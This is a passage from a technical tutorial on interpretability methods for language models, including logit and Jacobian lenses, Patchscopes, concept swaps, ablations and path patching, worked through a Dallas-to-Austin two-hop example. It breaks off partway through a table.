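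A probe can also do part of the lookup itself. If it is trained on examples about Dallas, Houston and El Paso, it may learn to recognise those three names, which would work even if the model had never linked them to Texas. Testing the probe on cities left out of its training examples guards against this. Another useful check is to train a probe on the vectors that enter the first layer. If that probe does well, success at later layers is weak evidence that the model has looked anything up.

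### Placing the vector in another prompt

Ghandeharioun and colleagues' *Patchscopes* method uses the model itself as the decoder. The researcher writes a second prompt, such as a list of names with short descriptions that ends in a placeholder "x". While the model processes this prompt, the researcher replaces the vector at "x" with the one saved from "Dallas" and lets the model continue the text. The continuation can be several words long, and the method needs no training. It assumes that the model will process the inserted vector as it would a vector it had computed at that position.

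The model keeps computing after the patch, which makes its output hard to interpret. If it writes "a city in Texas", the saved vector may have contained Texas, or only Dallas, with the later layers of the second run adding the state. A prompt that asks the model to repeat "x" is less likely to make it look up anything new, but doesn't rule this out. Researchers have also used Patchscopes to study the order in which a model resolves the entities in a two-hop question.

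### Deriving the Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues' own readout, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, is based on what a vector would cause the model to say. To derive it, start with the vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and change it by a small amount $\delta$. The later layers carry the change forward, to the final-layer vector at the same position and at every later position $t'$. If $\delta$ is small enough, the result is nearly linear:

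$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The matrix of derivatives is called a *Jacobian*. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how much the $i$-th number of the final vector changes per unit change in the $j$-th number of the earlier vector.

A Jacobian from one prompt reflects what the model happens to be doing in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues therefore computed Jacobians on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, similar to the text on which models first train. They averaged over the passages, over all starting positions and over all positions from there onward:

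$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\sum_{t}\sum_{t' \ge t}\frac{\partial h^{(p)}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h^{(p)}_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $p$ runs over the passages and $N$ is the number of terms in the sum. The result is one matrix for each layer, which the researcher can then apply to any prompt:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix turns this back into the logit lens. In the example with two numbers, later layers swap the first number with the second, so

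$$J h = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the readout is now Texas.

The averaging separates a general tendency to output a word from the use of a concept in one context. The table below uses invented numbers to show how slightly strengthening a Texas representation affects three logits.

| Context | "Texas" | "Austin" | "Houston" |
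|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Asks for the state's capital | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Asks for the state's largest city | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Asks which state it is | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Travel article | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *Average* | *0.6* | *0.3* | *0.3* |

On the first prompt alone, the strongest effect is on "Austin", so a reader could conclude from that prompt's Jacobian that the vector represents Austin. But the effects on "Austin" and "Houston" depend on the question and shrink in the average, where "Texas" ranks highest because a model that is representing Texas is somewhat more likely to output "Texas" in many contexts. Including later positions also matters, because the word may only become appropriate several tokens later.

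The derivation has a gap because derivatives describe small changes, but the readout multiplies the whole vector by $J_\ell$. This treats all the later layers as one linear step, although they are nonlinear. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) offers a partial justification. By Stein's lemma, when a function's inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, its average derivative equals the slope of its best linear fit. The J-lens should therefore come close to the best linear readout, with errors that depend on how far real activations are from Gaussian and how far real layers are from linear.

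The formula also gives every word its own direction at each layer. As *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) sets out, the score for a word $w$ is the inner product of $h_\ell$ with a vector

$$d_\ell(w) = J_\ell^{\top}\,\Gamma^{\top} u_w$$

where $u_w$ is the word's row in the unembedding matrix and $\Gamma$ contains the fixed scaling factors of the final normalisation. The rest of the normalisation divides every word's score by the same positive number, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A researcher can track "Texas" and "California" from layer to layer with these two directions alone.

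### Spiders and sums

The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8". On the Mars prompt, the readout goes from "color" to "Mars" to "red".

Arithmetic makes the order of the steps easier to follow. Gurnee and colleagues gave the larger Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it correctly answered 49. The obvious method is to compute 21, then 42, then 49. At the last position, all three numbers rank low through about the first third of the layers and then rise together. They separate at about 71 per cent of the depth, where 21 reaches first place. The number 42 follows about eight percentage points later, and 49 ranks first only in the final layers.

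The numbers start to rise at about the same time, so the evidence for this sequence is the order in which they reach the top. The gap between 21 and 42 is also small. It is eight percentage points of depth, or about two of the 25 evenly spaced layers that Gurnee and colleagues mostly report. But they also patched activations in this task and found that the numbers affect the answer at the same depths at which the lens shows them, so the order is much less likely to be an artifact of the readout. The order may not hold for every kind of question, since *Layer-Order Inversion* reports that the later concept is often easier to decode.

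For a broader comparison, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts with known intermediates and checked whether each intermediate appeared among the top words at any layer. The J-lens did better than the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six, even when they built it from as few as ten passages. But its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop questions, and the logit lens requires no preparation, so the logit lens is a sensible place to start with the Dallas prompt.

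Searching every layer also gives a word many chances to appear. With the top ten words from each of 25 layers, "Texas" could appear in 250 places, so the researcher should also count how often "California" or "Ohio" appears. *U-Space* (2026), which uses the J-lens to study uncertainty, avoids the search by fixing the readout layer in advance at two-thirds of the model's depth.

Most of these results come from Anthropic's models, which outsiders can't inspect. But Neel Nanda replicated some of the paper's findings on an open-weight model, in a set of invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues.

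### Where in the model the readouts make sense

In Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readouts are meaningful from about 38 to 92 per cent of the model's depth. If the same fractions applied to a 32-layer model, they would cover roughly layers 12 to 29. Gurnee and colleagues chose these boundaries from several statistics that change at about the same depths. Before 38 per cent, the scores look much like random noise. After that point, a few words stand out, and the top word tends to persist from one position to the next. Beyond 92 per cent, the readout mostly gives the next token, so at the final "is" it would probably show "Austin" regardless of how the model reached that answer.

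Because these statistics come from the lens, an empty early readout could reflect a weakness of the lens rather than a lack of content. Gurnee and colleagues also looked for the lower boundary by blending the input vectors for two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the internal vector shifted gradually with the mixture. From about 38 per cent of the model's depth onward, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

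Something seems to change at that depth, but this doesn't show that earlier layers lack intermediate concepts. The experiments by Agarwal and by Geva and colleagues suggest that early layers hold useful information about a subject at the subject's own position, so a model might well link Dallas to Texas before the J-lens can show it.

Newer versions of the lens are meant to work at earlier layers. The R-lens, which *U-Space* credits to Blank and colleagues, changes how derivatives pass backwards through the layers so that fewer errors accumulate. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace another part of the noise to certain positions in the training passages, where the derivatives corrupt the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and learns weights that mostly discard the bad groups. In their preliminary tests, it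 found intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier version.

### Concepts without a single-token name

The logit lens and the J-lens can only produce tokens from the model's vocabulary. "Texas" is usually one token, but "New Mexico" is usually two, and its first token also begins "New York" and "New Jersey". In a prompt about Albuquerque, a high score for "New" would be hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues encountered this problem with a question whose intermediate was photosynthesis, for which the J-lens gave only "phot". Across 126 two-hop prompts, the J-lens's success fell sharply as the intermediate's name got longer.

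They also built a *template lens*, which has a direction for each of about 12,700 common words of any length. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that led up to the word and stopped just before it. They averaged the model's vectors at the ends of those passages, then adjusted the average to bring out what distinguished that word from the others. This lens worked about equally well for short and long names. Like the tuned lens, though, it is based on what the model is about to output and sometimes shows the answer too early.

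A list of words also leaves out how they relate. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" all appear, the readout doesn't show whether the model has connected the number eight to the legs or the legs to the spider.

### Turning activations into sentences

Several newer tools produce sentences instead. *LatentQA* trains a second language model to answer open-ended questions about activations. This training requires some activations whose contents the researchers already know, so that they can supply suitable answers.

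Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues removed most of that requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Their method uses two further copies of the model under study. One copy turns a vector $h$ into a written explanation, and the other reconstructs the vector from the explanation alone. Training rewards the first copy for making $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$ small, where $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. Both copies are first trained on summaries of the text that produced the vector, because otherwise the explanations are nonsense. After full training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

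In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The explanation for the vector at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit in the explanation with a mouse and the carrots with cheese, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activity. The edit worked about half the time, and the second line then usually ended in "mouse" or "house".

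The explanations also contain false details, which the researchers call confabulations. For a text about a historical dynasty, an explanation might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. For the Dallas prompt, "a question about US geography" would therefore be more trustworthy than the name of a particular state, but the state is the intermediate concept we want to identify.

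Reconstruction is also an imperfect test of whether an explanation has captured the intermediate concept. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the part of an activation that the J-lens can express in words never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the activation's variance. An explanation could therefore omit Texas and still score well. The copy that writes the explanation is also a capable language model, so it might infer Texas from a vector that contained only Dallas, as the decoder in Patchscopes might.

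Anthropic's interest in reading activations is partly practical. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey warns that outputs and written reasoning may reveal fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. A monitor only has to flag cases for someone to examine, so a useful monitoring tool may still be too unreliable to establish that a model represented Texas at a given layer.

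### Readable but unused, and used but unreadable

A readout can be correct but irrelevant to the answer, as with the Spanish passage and the countries in Merin's experiments. In a simpler case, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. It copied the sentence, and in the middle of the word "crookedly" the top J-lens word over a range of layers was "orange", although nothing in the copied text depended on oranges.

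A model can also use information that the lens does not show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, which requires some record of how many characters it has written. No numbers appeared among the top J-lens words. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions in the same passage. The model evidently had the information even without the question, but in a form that the lens could not read. Similarly, if "Texas" does not appear on the Dallas prompt, the model might still be using it.

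A readout is therefore best used to find candidates for an intervention. For the spider prompt, Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the J-lens directions for "spider" and "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

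## Swapping only the intermediate concept

Patching the whole vector at "Dallas" replaces the city and perhaps the answer, as well as the state. A successful patch therefore doesn't show that replacing Texas changed the prediction, even if "Texas" can be decoded from the same vector.

A more informative experiment leaves Dallas unchanged, replaces only the intermediate concept, Texas, with California, and checks whether the answer becomes "Sacramento". Merin did this kind of experiment by partially replacing one country with another. Gurnee and colleagues ran many more in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), using a method that doesn't need a second prompt.

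### Exchanging two coordinates

The method needs one direction for each of two concepts. Gurnee and colleagues used J-lens vectors, the directions that the lens assigns to individual words. Let $v_1$ be the vector for Texas and $v_2$ the vector for California, and let $V$ be the matrix that has them as its two columns. For a residual-stream vector $h$, the swap is

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\,(s(c) - c)$$

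Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. It gives the two coordinates in $c$, which are the amounts of $v_1$ and $v_2$ that together come closest to $h$. The function $s$ swaps these two coordinates.

Suppose $h = (3, 0.5, 2)$, and the concept vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, with $v_1 = (1,0,0)$ and $v_2 = (0,1,0)$. Then $c = (3, 0.5)$ and $s(c) = (0.5, 3)$, so

$$h' = (3, 0.5, 2) + (-2.5, 2.5, 0) = (0.5, 3, 2)$$

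The vector now contains as much California as it had Texas. The 2 in the third place, which might stand for Dallas, is unchanged.

The formula uses a pseudoinverse because real concept vectors usually overlap. If the Texas vector is $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and the California vector is $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, a vector made of 3 parts Texas and 0.5 parts California is $(3.3, 0.4)$. Its inner product with the California vector is 2.3, but most of that comes from the overlap with Texas. The pseudoinverse recovers the 3 and the 0.5. However, it doesn't correct for overlap with other concept vectors. If the direction for Dallas overlaps with the one for Texas, the swap will also change the component along the Dallas direction.

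The swap changes $h$ by $(c_1 - c_2)(v_2 - v_1)$. It therefore moves $h$ along a single line, by a distance that depends on how much more Texas than California $h$ contained. If $h$ contained about the same amount of each, the swap barely changes it.

In their two-hop experiments, Gurnee and colleagues applied the swap at every token position. When swapping at several layers, a plain exchange at each layer would undo the previous one, so they used a clamped version that holds the coordinates at their new values.

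### From eight legs to six

Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6, even though the swap contained no instruction about legs. The later layers apparently looked up the number of legs for whichever animal was represented.

Swapping also changed the output when the intermediate was not a fact. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the J-lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers swapped the intermediate "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the model had been using the planned rhyme to choose the words leading up to it. The researchers also asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". Swapping the vectors for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for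 "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long". Because the swapped-in words were English and the answer was still Chinese, the change is hard to explain as a simple push towards saying those words.

These are selected examples. In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues took 50 two-hop factual prompts and swapped the true intermediate in each for a random concept from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top prediction. Swaps succeeded in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

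Nearly a third of the swaps failed even in the larger models, and some of those failures may come from the vectors. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded less often than J-lens swaps in all three models, so a poor choice of direction can hide a real effect. Names that span several tokens are especially hard to swap. Swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven should change the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, but the J-lens has vectors only for the fragments "tch" and "beeth". Swapping those fragments failed, but swapping whole-name directions from the template lens worked. A failed swap on a prompt about Albuquerque would therefore be weak evidence that the model had not used New Mexico.

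### An answer hidden in the concept vector

The vector for "ant" might contain a little of the vector for "6". If so, the swap could work by inserting the answer directly, without the model looking up how many legs an ant has.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this in Sonnet 4.5 by swapping either the intermediates (spider and ant) or the answers (8 and 6) over different ranges of layers. If the ant vector worked only because it partly encoded the answer 6, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. But the swap of intermediates took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent of the model's depth. In a 32-layer model that would be five or six layers, enough for a lookup in between.

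In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Neel Nanda considers a subtler alternative. The model might have a general direction for French things, which gives "France" when combined with a direction for countries and "Paris" when combined with one for capitals. Given the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", it could then work out "French" and "capital" in parallel and add them together. Changing the France vector would change the answer, even though the model had not first identified France and then found its capital.

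If that were right, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well in the middle layers. In Gurnee and colleagues' results, swapping the intermediate clearly worked better there, which Nanda regards as good evidence against the alternative. But when Nanda's team replicated the experiment on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps worked about equally well on some of the prompts Nanda looked at. The comparison in Sonnet 4.5 is also a median over trials in which the swap succeeded, so it is weak evidence about any one prompt. Someone studying the Dallas prompt would need to run both swaps, Texas for California and Austin for Sacramento, and compare the depths at which they work.

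### Which part of the representation matters

The J-lens finds only the part of a representation that disposes the model to say certain words. A model's full representation of Texas may include much else, and the answer might depend on that instead. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation of each intermediate without using the lens. This was a difference-in-averages probe, which they then split into two parts:

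- *A verbalizable part*, the best approximation to the probe that one can make by adding up positive amounts of 25 J-lens vectors. It typically accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance.
- *The remainder*, which accounted for everything else.

Across 90 two-hop prompts, swapping the verbalizable part alone produced the answer for the new intermediate in 61 per cent of trials, about the same as swapping the J-lens vectors (60 per cent). Swapping the remainder alone did so in only 28 per cent, even though it accounts for much more of the variance.

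Even that 28 per cent could have depended on the verbalizable part indirectly. A later layer might infer the country from the remainder of "France" in an early layer and write the verbalizable part back in. When the researchers swapped the remainder again while clamping the verbalizable coordinates of the intermediate to their values from the unmodified run, the success rate fell to 6 per cent.

The difference between 61 and 28 per cent is perhaps less surprising than it looks. J-lens vectors are by definition directions with a large average effect on the output, and Gurnee and colleagues also found that in the middle of the model, the next MLP layer amplifies them up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. A change along them should therefore affect the output more than a change of similar size elsewhere. The clamping result is harder to explain this way, because it measures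 the remainder's own effect while the verbalizable coordinates are held fixed. For these prompts, nearly all of the intermediate's measured influence passed through a small part of its representation.

### The same swap under many questions

If a vector represents a country, the model should be able to use it to answer any question about that country. Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of", and made the same swap from France to China in each. The model gave China's capital, language and continent. This rules out one alternative explanation, that the swap simply inserts the word "Beijing".

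The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and twelve pairs of concepts for each question. Of the 192 swaps, 76 made the expected answer the model's top choice. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. In the three-number example, double strength would turn $(3, 0.5, 2)$ into $(-2, 5.5, 2)$, making the Texas component negative and the California component larger than the Texas component was originally. Nanda suggests that this may still help because a J-lens vector is a noisy estimate of the direction the model uses, so a normal swap removes only a fraction of the concept. A stronger swap removes more of the concept but also adds more noise.

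Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, and failures were concentrated where the original concept's J-lens vector was weak before the swap. Gurnee and colleagues offer two interpretations for numbers. The model may handle small integers outside the verbalizable part of its activity, or it may represent them within that part but along directions that don't match their word vectors. Initial strength is linked to success partly because the size of the swap depends on the difference between the two concepts' coordinates, so a concept that starts out weak gets a small change whether or not the model uses it.

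The failures may also occur because "France" appears in the prompt, while the model has to infer "Texas" in the Dallas prompt. Early MLPs gather a subject's attributes at the subject's position, so the vector at "France" may already contain Paris, French and Europe by the time a swap begins in the middle layers. Replacing the country would leave those attributes in place. An inferred intermediate becomes available later, so a swap may be more likely to happen before the model uses it.

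### Tasks that ignore the swap

The full version of the Spanish-passage experiment used eight passages and compared several tasks that all require some sensitivity to the passage's language.

Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed essentially every answer to questions about the language across the eight passages. For example, the model gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for "hello", and named the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. But the swap had almost no effect when the model had to continue the passage or notice that someone had inserted a sentence in another language. The name of the language appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all the tasks, so a readout alone could not have shown which tasks the swap would affect.

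Gurnee and colleagues made the swap only at the question's tokens, which left the passage's vectors unchanged. This weakens the result, because the model might have continued in Spanish by using information from those vectors.

Their experiment on line lengths avoids this problem because the swap covered every position. It turned any count in the forties into the corresponding count in the sixties. When they asked the model how long a line was, its answer changed from 46 to 65, and when they asked for the first letter of that number, it changed from F to S. But when they asked the model to continue the text, it still broke its lines in the old place. The results were similar across eleven passages. The model therefore broke its lines using some record of the width outside the coordinates that the researchers had changed.

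In the Dallas case, a swap can show whether the model uses "Texas" to name a capital, but not whether it uses "Texas" in other tasks. For example, the model might represent Texas while reading about a delayed flight from Dallas, yet finish the sentence the same way after Texas is swapped for California.

### Removing the strongest concepts

Gurnee and colleagues also removed concepts without putting anything in their place. At each position, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and deleted the residual stream's component along each of them. To avoid deleting the answer, they spared any word among the model's ten most likely outputs in a normal run. They call the ablation light, medium or heavy depending on how wide a band of layers it covers.

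On their two-hop prompts, Sonnet 4.5 normally scored close to 100 per cent. Heavy ablation reduced this to nearly zero. Its predictions of ordinary text changed much less, so the ablation had not just broken the model. On a wider set of fourteen tasks, the effects were uneven:

| Little or no loss under heavy ablation | Well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | Open trivia questions (TriviaQA) |
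| Finding an answer in a given passage | Two-hop questions |
| Judging sentiment | Completing analogies |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translation and summarising |

Performance on mathematics problems dropped considerably less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. Presumably a model that has written down "Texas" no longer needs to hold it internally.

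Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one-step recall of a single fact is one of the automatic tasks a model can do without the verbalizable part of its activity. The MMLU score fits that suggestion, but the TriviaQA score doesn't fit well, because many trivia questions also ask for one fact.

MMLU supplies four possible answers, so the model only has to recognise the right one, whereas TriviaQA requires it to produce a name. Trivia questions also tend to describe their subject instead of naming it, so a question about "the 1976 film set in a Philadelphia boxing gym" has an unstated intermediate step, identifying the film. A third possibility is that the model looks up an answer early and moves it to the end later, and the ablation deletes it on the way. The ablation spares the most likely outputs, which protects "Austin" at the end of the Dallas prompt, where the model is about to say it. It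 may not protect "Austin" at the position of "Dallas", where the most likely next word is something like "is".

The results therefore don't yet establish that single facts bypass these representations. They also make the collapse on two-hop questions harder to interpret, since damage to each single lookup could cause some of it. One could check this by running the same ablation on "The capital of Texas is" and on a question about which state Dallas is in. If the model still answered both correctly but failed on the combined question, losing the intermediate concept would be a much better explanation.

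### Dormant routes

A swap can also give the expected answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and computes its output as

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The output always equals the input, and the signal travels through $h_3$. The number $h_1$ also varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Changing $h_2$ would change the output, but $h_2$ is dormant because it is always zero.

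We run the network on 1 and patch in the activity from a run on 5, but only along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. This changes the hidden numbers from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if we had patched $h_3$. The patch changes the output because it uses the difference in $h_1$, which does not affect the output, to activate $h_2$, which is normally zero. Someone who saw only the outputs could mistakenly conclude that the network stores its input along this direction.

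Makelov and colleagues found what they believe is the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about John and Mary. They looked for a single direction that the model uses to represent which name came first, using *distributed alignment search*, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the output as intended. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names each patch removed. At 100 per cent, the two names have equal logits on average.

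| What the patch replaced | In the neurons of MLP layer 8 | In the residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual-stream direction behaved as expected of a genuine one. In the MLP, most of the direction's effect depended on a component that the layer's output matrix ignores, and replacing the whole activation worked slightly worse than changing nothing. Such directions are probably easy to find. This MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its neuron activity have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

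They found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, such as one that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They also showed that, in a range of middle layers, editing a fact with ROME is nearly equivalent to intervening along one such direction. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits worked regardless of where causal tracing had located the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that representations in real networks naturally spread into dimensions that later components don't use, and that a test which penalises this will reject good explanations. In the tiny network, they applied the test to $h_3$, the direction that everyone agrees is genuine. The part of $h_3$ that the output depends on is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with that part alone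 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so it produces a fifth of the full change.

That figure depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. By the same calculation, the suspect direction keeps two-fifths of its effect, more than the genuine one. If both parts are rescaled to length 1, as the usual patching formula assumes, both give the full output of 5. The test therefore fails to pick out $h_3$ either way, and Wu and colleagues are right that it can't be relied on here. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden numbers would make the suspect direction look like the genuine one. They argue that in a transformer, the same rotation would have to mix the activity of an MLP and the residual stream, which have different functions.

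Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The logit score can make such a failure look impressive, because lowering the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point, arguing that a component that removes half the logit difference matters because three like it would change the answer. In the factual experiments, Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only return the answer from the other prompt, so Wu and colleagues recommend fitting on many examples and testing on new ones.

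The two groups are closer on the practical question than their language suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the residual-stream direction changed the answer in 70 per cent of cases and the MLP direction in 4 per cent, much as Makelov and colleagues had found. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because everything earlier layers compute at a position has to pass through it.

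Gurnee and colleagues' swaps meet several of these concerns because they act on the residual stream and use vectors derived from general text, not fitted to the test prompts. But J-lens vectors are chosen for their effect on the output, so one of them might still act through a route that the model doesn't use on ordinary prompts. Before trusting a swap from Texas to California, a researcher should measure both coordinates on a range of real prompts about cities in the two states. The coordinates should differ between the states without any intervention, and the swapped values should fall within the range the model normally produces. Another comparison is to patch in the whole residual-stream vector from the Oakland prompt at the same positions and layers. If that has no effect while the much smaller swap works, the swap probably acts through one of these unused routes.

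The researcher should also choose the swap's layers and strength using one set of cities, test them on another, and then vary the question. If the Dallas prompt asks for the state's largest city, exchanging Texas for California should change "Houston" to "Los Angeles". If the swap produces "Sacramento" instead, the vector encoded an answer, California's capital, rather than the state.

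## Separating direct effects from effects through later layers

Swapping Texas for California can show that the answer depends on the state, but not which later components use it. The Texas representation might raise the logit of "Austin" directly, or it might activate a later component that does. To separate these possibilities, researchers measure what a component adds directly to the answer, then trace the rest of its influence along specific paths through later layers.

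### Reading a contribution from the sum

Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the final vector at a position is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything that the attention heads and MLPs added there. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and adding up, so each component has its own share of every logit. *Direct logit attribution* calculates that share. If a component's output at the last position is $c$, its direct contribution to Austin's lead over Sacramento is

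$$\text{DLA}(c) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,c^{\top} G\,(u_{\text{Austin}} - u_{\text{Sacramento}})$$

where $u_w$ is the row for the word $w$ in the unembedding matrix, $G$ contains the fixed scaling factors of the final normalisation, and $\sigma$ measures the size of the whole final vector.

The shares aren't quite independent, because $\sigma$ depends on every component. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) therefore holds $\sigma$ at its value from the normal run. The shares then add up exactly for that run, but they don't exactly predict the effect of removing a component, since that would also change $\sigma$.

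Only components at the last position contribute directly, because only their outputs enter the final sum. An MLP that adds the concept of Texas at the position of "Dallas" therefore has a direct contribution of exactly zero, however much the answer depends on it.

Later layers can also undo a direct contribution. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven open model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. For example, a component might add 0.4 to Austin's lead and the next layer subtract 0.3 in response. Direct logit attribution gives both numbers correctly, but doesn't show that the subtraction depends on the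 addition.

### Patching a single path

*Path patching* can show such dependence, because it changes what one component receives from another and leaves the other routes alone. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used it to study the sentences about John and Mary in GPT-2 small. For the Dallas prompt, suppose that one attention head (the sender) copies the state to the final "is", and that a later component (the receiver) promotes the capital. The procedure would be:

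1. Run the model on the Dallas prompt and save the output of every component.
2. Run it on the Oakland prompt and save the sender's output, which should now carry California.
3. Run it on the Dallas prompt with the sender's output from the Oakland run, holding every other component before the receiver at its Dallas value. Save the input that reaches the receiver.
4. Run the Dallas prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the one from step 3. Let all later components respond, and measure the logit difference.

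If the logit difference falls from 3.0 to 1.2, the path from sender to receiver accounts for 1.8 of the original 3.0. A receiver that looks up the capital of whichever state it receives should raise the logit for "Sacramento" as well as lower the logit for "Austin".

The researcher measures the sender's direct effect on the output by making the final residual stream the receiver. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) does this more simply by swapping the component's output just before the final normalisation, so the change cannot pass through any later layers.

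Studies differ in what they hold fixed. *Interpretability in the Wild* fixes only the other attention heads and lets the MLPs change, so a "direct" path between two heads may run through several MLPs. This could hide an important step in factual recall, where an MLP may turn Texas into Austin. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) holds nothing fixed between sender and receiver, so its scores include every route between two heads and can't establish that one directly affects the other.

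Researchers can also patch a longer path, such as one from a head through a particular MLP to the model's output. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) does this by giving each component that reads another component's output its own copy of the computation that produced that output. One copy can then process the Oakland prompt while the others process the Dallas prompt.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend moving from coarse to fine patching methods, with path patching last. Unlike ordinary patching, path patching can distinguish a chain from A to B to C from the same chain with an added direct link from A to C.

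### Four answers from one small network

Suppose that a Texas feature at the final "is" has an activity of 4. Each unit adds 0.1 directly to the logit difference between Austin and Sacramento. Each unit also adds 0.5 to the activity of a "say Austin" feature, one that promotes the word "Austin", and each unit of that feature adds 0.8 to the logit difference. (These numbers are invented, but researchers estimate links of this kind when they build graphs of features.) The contributions are

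$$\text{direct: } 4 \times 0.1 = 0.4 \qquad \text{through "say Austin": } 4 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 1.6$$

and the total effect is 2.0.

Direct logit attribution would assign 0.4 to Texas and 1.6 to "say Austin", so Texas would look fairly unimportant even though all 2.0 depends on it. The total effects are 2.0 for Texas and 1.6 for "say Austin", which add up to 3.6 because they count the shared path twice.

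Now add a late component that makes up for 0.7 of the loss when Texas is missing. Removing Texas lowers the logit difference by only 1.3. The same network can now give four different answers to the question of how much Texas matters:

| What the researcher does | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---:|
| Removes Texas and holds everything later fixed | 0.4 |
| Lets only "say Austin" respond to the removal | 1.6 |
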